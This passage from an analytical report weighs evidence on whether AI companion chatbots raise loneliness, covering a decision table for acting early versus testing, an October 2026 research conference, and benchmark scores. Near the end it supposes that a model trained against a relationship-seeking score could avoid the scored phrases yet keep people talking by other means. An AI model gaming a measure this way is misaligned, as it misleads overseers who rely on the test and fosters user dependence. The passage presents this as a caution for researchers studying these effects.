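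Independent tests of protections are rare. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* cites an analysis of 20 years of online safety research, in which only 2% of studies were field experiments. Platforms run such tests constantly but keep most of the results private.

### The cost of a false alarm

The case for moving more slowly is that a mistaken warning could deprive people of benefits. Denton and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and note that people who already have a moderate number of friends may benefit most. They also mention relief from social anxiety and help for people who would face stigma if they sought treatment. A restriction based on the average user would remove these benefits too.

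A warning can do harm even when the risk is real. After American regulators warned in 2004 that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in young people, doctors prescribed fewer of them, and researchers still dispute whether more young people harmed themselves as a result. False alarms also reduce trust. Consumer Reports says it is accused of overreacting when it moves quickly and sees harm grow when it waits for consensus.

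Experts asked for a quick judgment may disagree. The scientific bodies that Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared disagreed about social media, even though they had far more time than a science court would have. Mansfield and colleagues fear that bans based on weak evidence could cause harm.

These objections are strongest against bans. It takes much less evidence to justify a trial of a milder chatbot setting, which the company can reverse within a day. Orben and Matias ask for a lower standard for such tests, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. They would still disagree about what to do when a harm is too slow for any quick test to detect.

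### Acting early, acting late and testing

Suppose 10 million people use a companion chatbot that may raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. If it does, it makes about 60,000 more of them severely lonely. The company could make the chatbot less relationship-seeking now, or wait two years for a cohort study. If the chatbot doesn't raise loneliness, the change would deprive some users of comfort and make 15,000 more severely lonely. The company could also test the change on a random half of users for a year and then act on the result.

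The table counts avoidable years of severe loneliness over the two years. It assumes that the change removes the harm completely, and that the results of both the test and the cohort study are correct.

| Choice | If the chatbot does harm | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Change it now | 0 | 30,000 |
| Wait two years | 120,000 | 0 |
| Test for one year | 30,000 | 7,500 |

Changing it now is better than waiting if the chance of harm is above 20%, because 0.2 × 120,000 equals 0.8 × 30,000. Testing is better than both when the chance is between about 8% and 43%. The threshold depends on the proposed action as well as the evidence. If a complete ban would leave 90,000 people severely lonely for two years, it would be better than waiting only if the chance of harm were above 60%.

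On the earlier assumptions, the pooled studies give the next version about a 66% chance of raising loneliness by at least 0.1 standard deviations, even though the range for its effect included zero. That chance easily justifies the milder change but barely justifies a ban, and it drops to 61% if the spread between versions is 0.10. A regulator who waited for the range to exclude zero would apply the same standard of proof to two very different decisions.

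For a slow harm, the one-year test is less attractive than the table suggests. It might miss a harm that takes longer than a year to appear, and the company would then remove a protection that people needed. If the loneliness lasted after people stopped using the chatbot, the harm from waiting would also exceed 120,000. How to weigh a teenager's lost friendships against the comfort of a housebound adult is a value judgment, so whoever sets the threshold should publish the weights.

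### What the October 2026 conference agreed

On 19 and 20 October 2026, psychologists met lawyers, parents and campaign groups at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, as Chatterjee (2026) reported in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*. The host was a new body that announced the outcome in the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

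- mental illness, including crises and deaths;
- thinking and learning;
- relationships and attachment;
- emotion and identity;
- overreliance and dependency;
- knowledge and information;
- the development of children and adolescents.

They also agreed to share research infrastructure, keep a living literature review and coordinate funding. Policy, legal and public health organisations committed to working with academic psychologists on safety testing.

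This is an agreement about what to study, not a finding that chatbots cause any of these problems. The most alarming statements came from campaigners. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event, said, "We are in a public health emergency." When the coalition launched in February, a lawyer for the children's campaign group Fairplay (2026) said AI chatbots and toys had "already caused serious harm".

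The researchers' public statements were narrower. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who helped convene the meeting, had surveyed more than 2,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in one American state. He said that two to four children in each classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. This finding doesn't show that AI caused the preference. In testimony to the US Senate the year before, he had called for independent long-term research (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein, 2025).

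The two groups overlap, because campaign organisations helped found the coalition and its literature review describes itself as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Its original name also contained the word "Harms", which it had dropped by October. Campaigners can bring money, public attention and access to families, but a living review run jointly with them will be more convincing if its editors publish in advance their rules for including studies and examine benefits as closely as harms.

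According to SmarterArticles, a workshop of more than 30 specialists for the World Health Organization recommended in March 2026 that governments treat generative AI as a public mental health concern and track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. None of the coalition's seven areas is about recording versions. The shared infrastructure would be a good place to start recording them, since an archive of test conversations with each major release would serve all seven areas.

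### Getting findings to developers in time

Suppose a company releases a version in January 2027, and researchers follow its users for two years and publish nine months later, in October 2029. By then, the company would have replaced its default model about 14 times if it changed models at the same pace as free ChatGPT did between August 2025 and October 2026.

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, acknowledge that long-term evidence generally arrives after a model has been developed and rarely shapes its training. Developers rely heavily on people's immediate ratings of single replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of replies more likely. A reply that comforts someone tonight can earn a high rating even if a hundred like it would leave that person with fewer friends. Denton and colleagues want methods for turning long-term findings into training targets and tests, but say the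 field still has to develop those methods.

Research on a trait could guide decisions about new models even when research on a single version would finish too late to act on. If cohort studies and trials showed that loneliness rises steeply once a model's relationship-seeking passes a certain level, a developer could test each candidate model in a day and retrain any that scored above that level. A result from 2029 would then help with models released in 2030, provided that the trait still affected users in the same way.

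Some of the necessary tests exist. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures of behaviour, using 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on supporting people's learning and skills. The models differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviour than in being helpful. This variation is useful for research because the effects of harmful behaviour are easier to detect when people's exposure to it varies widely.

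These scores measure how models behave towards simulated users, and nobody yet knows which of them predict what happens to real people. Testing all 809 for a link to loneliness at the 5% significance level would produce about 40 links by chance, so researchers should decide in advance which few to test.

A score may also stop predicting harm once a developer trains against it. A model could learn to avoid every phrase scored as relationship-seeking but keep people talking in some other way, much as the heart drugs in CAST suppressed extra beats without saving lives. An outside body could keep some tests secret from developers, and researchers could follow a continuing cohort to check every year whether versions with lower scores still leave people less lonely.

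Developers would also have to decide how far to override what users want. Denton and colleagues raise the problem of paternalism and ask whose welfare a company should pursue, over what period and by whose values. An adult who knows the risks may still prefer an affectionate companion. A company could make a less warm setting the default and let adults change it. Researchers would need to record that choice, because people who turned the warmth back up would probably differ from those who didn't.
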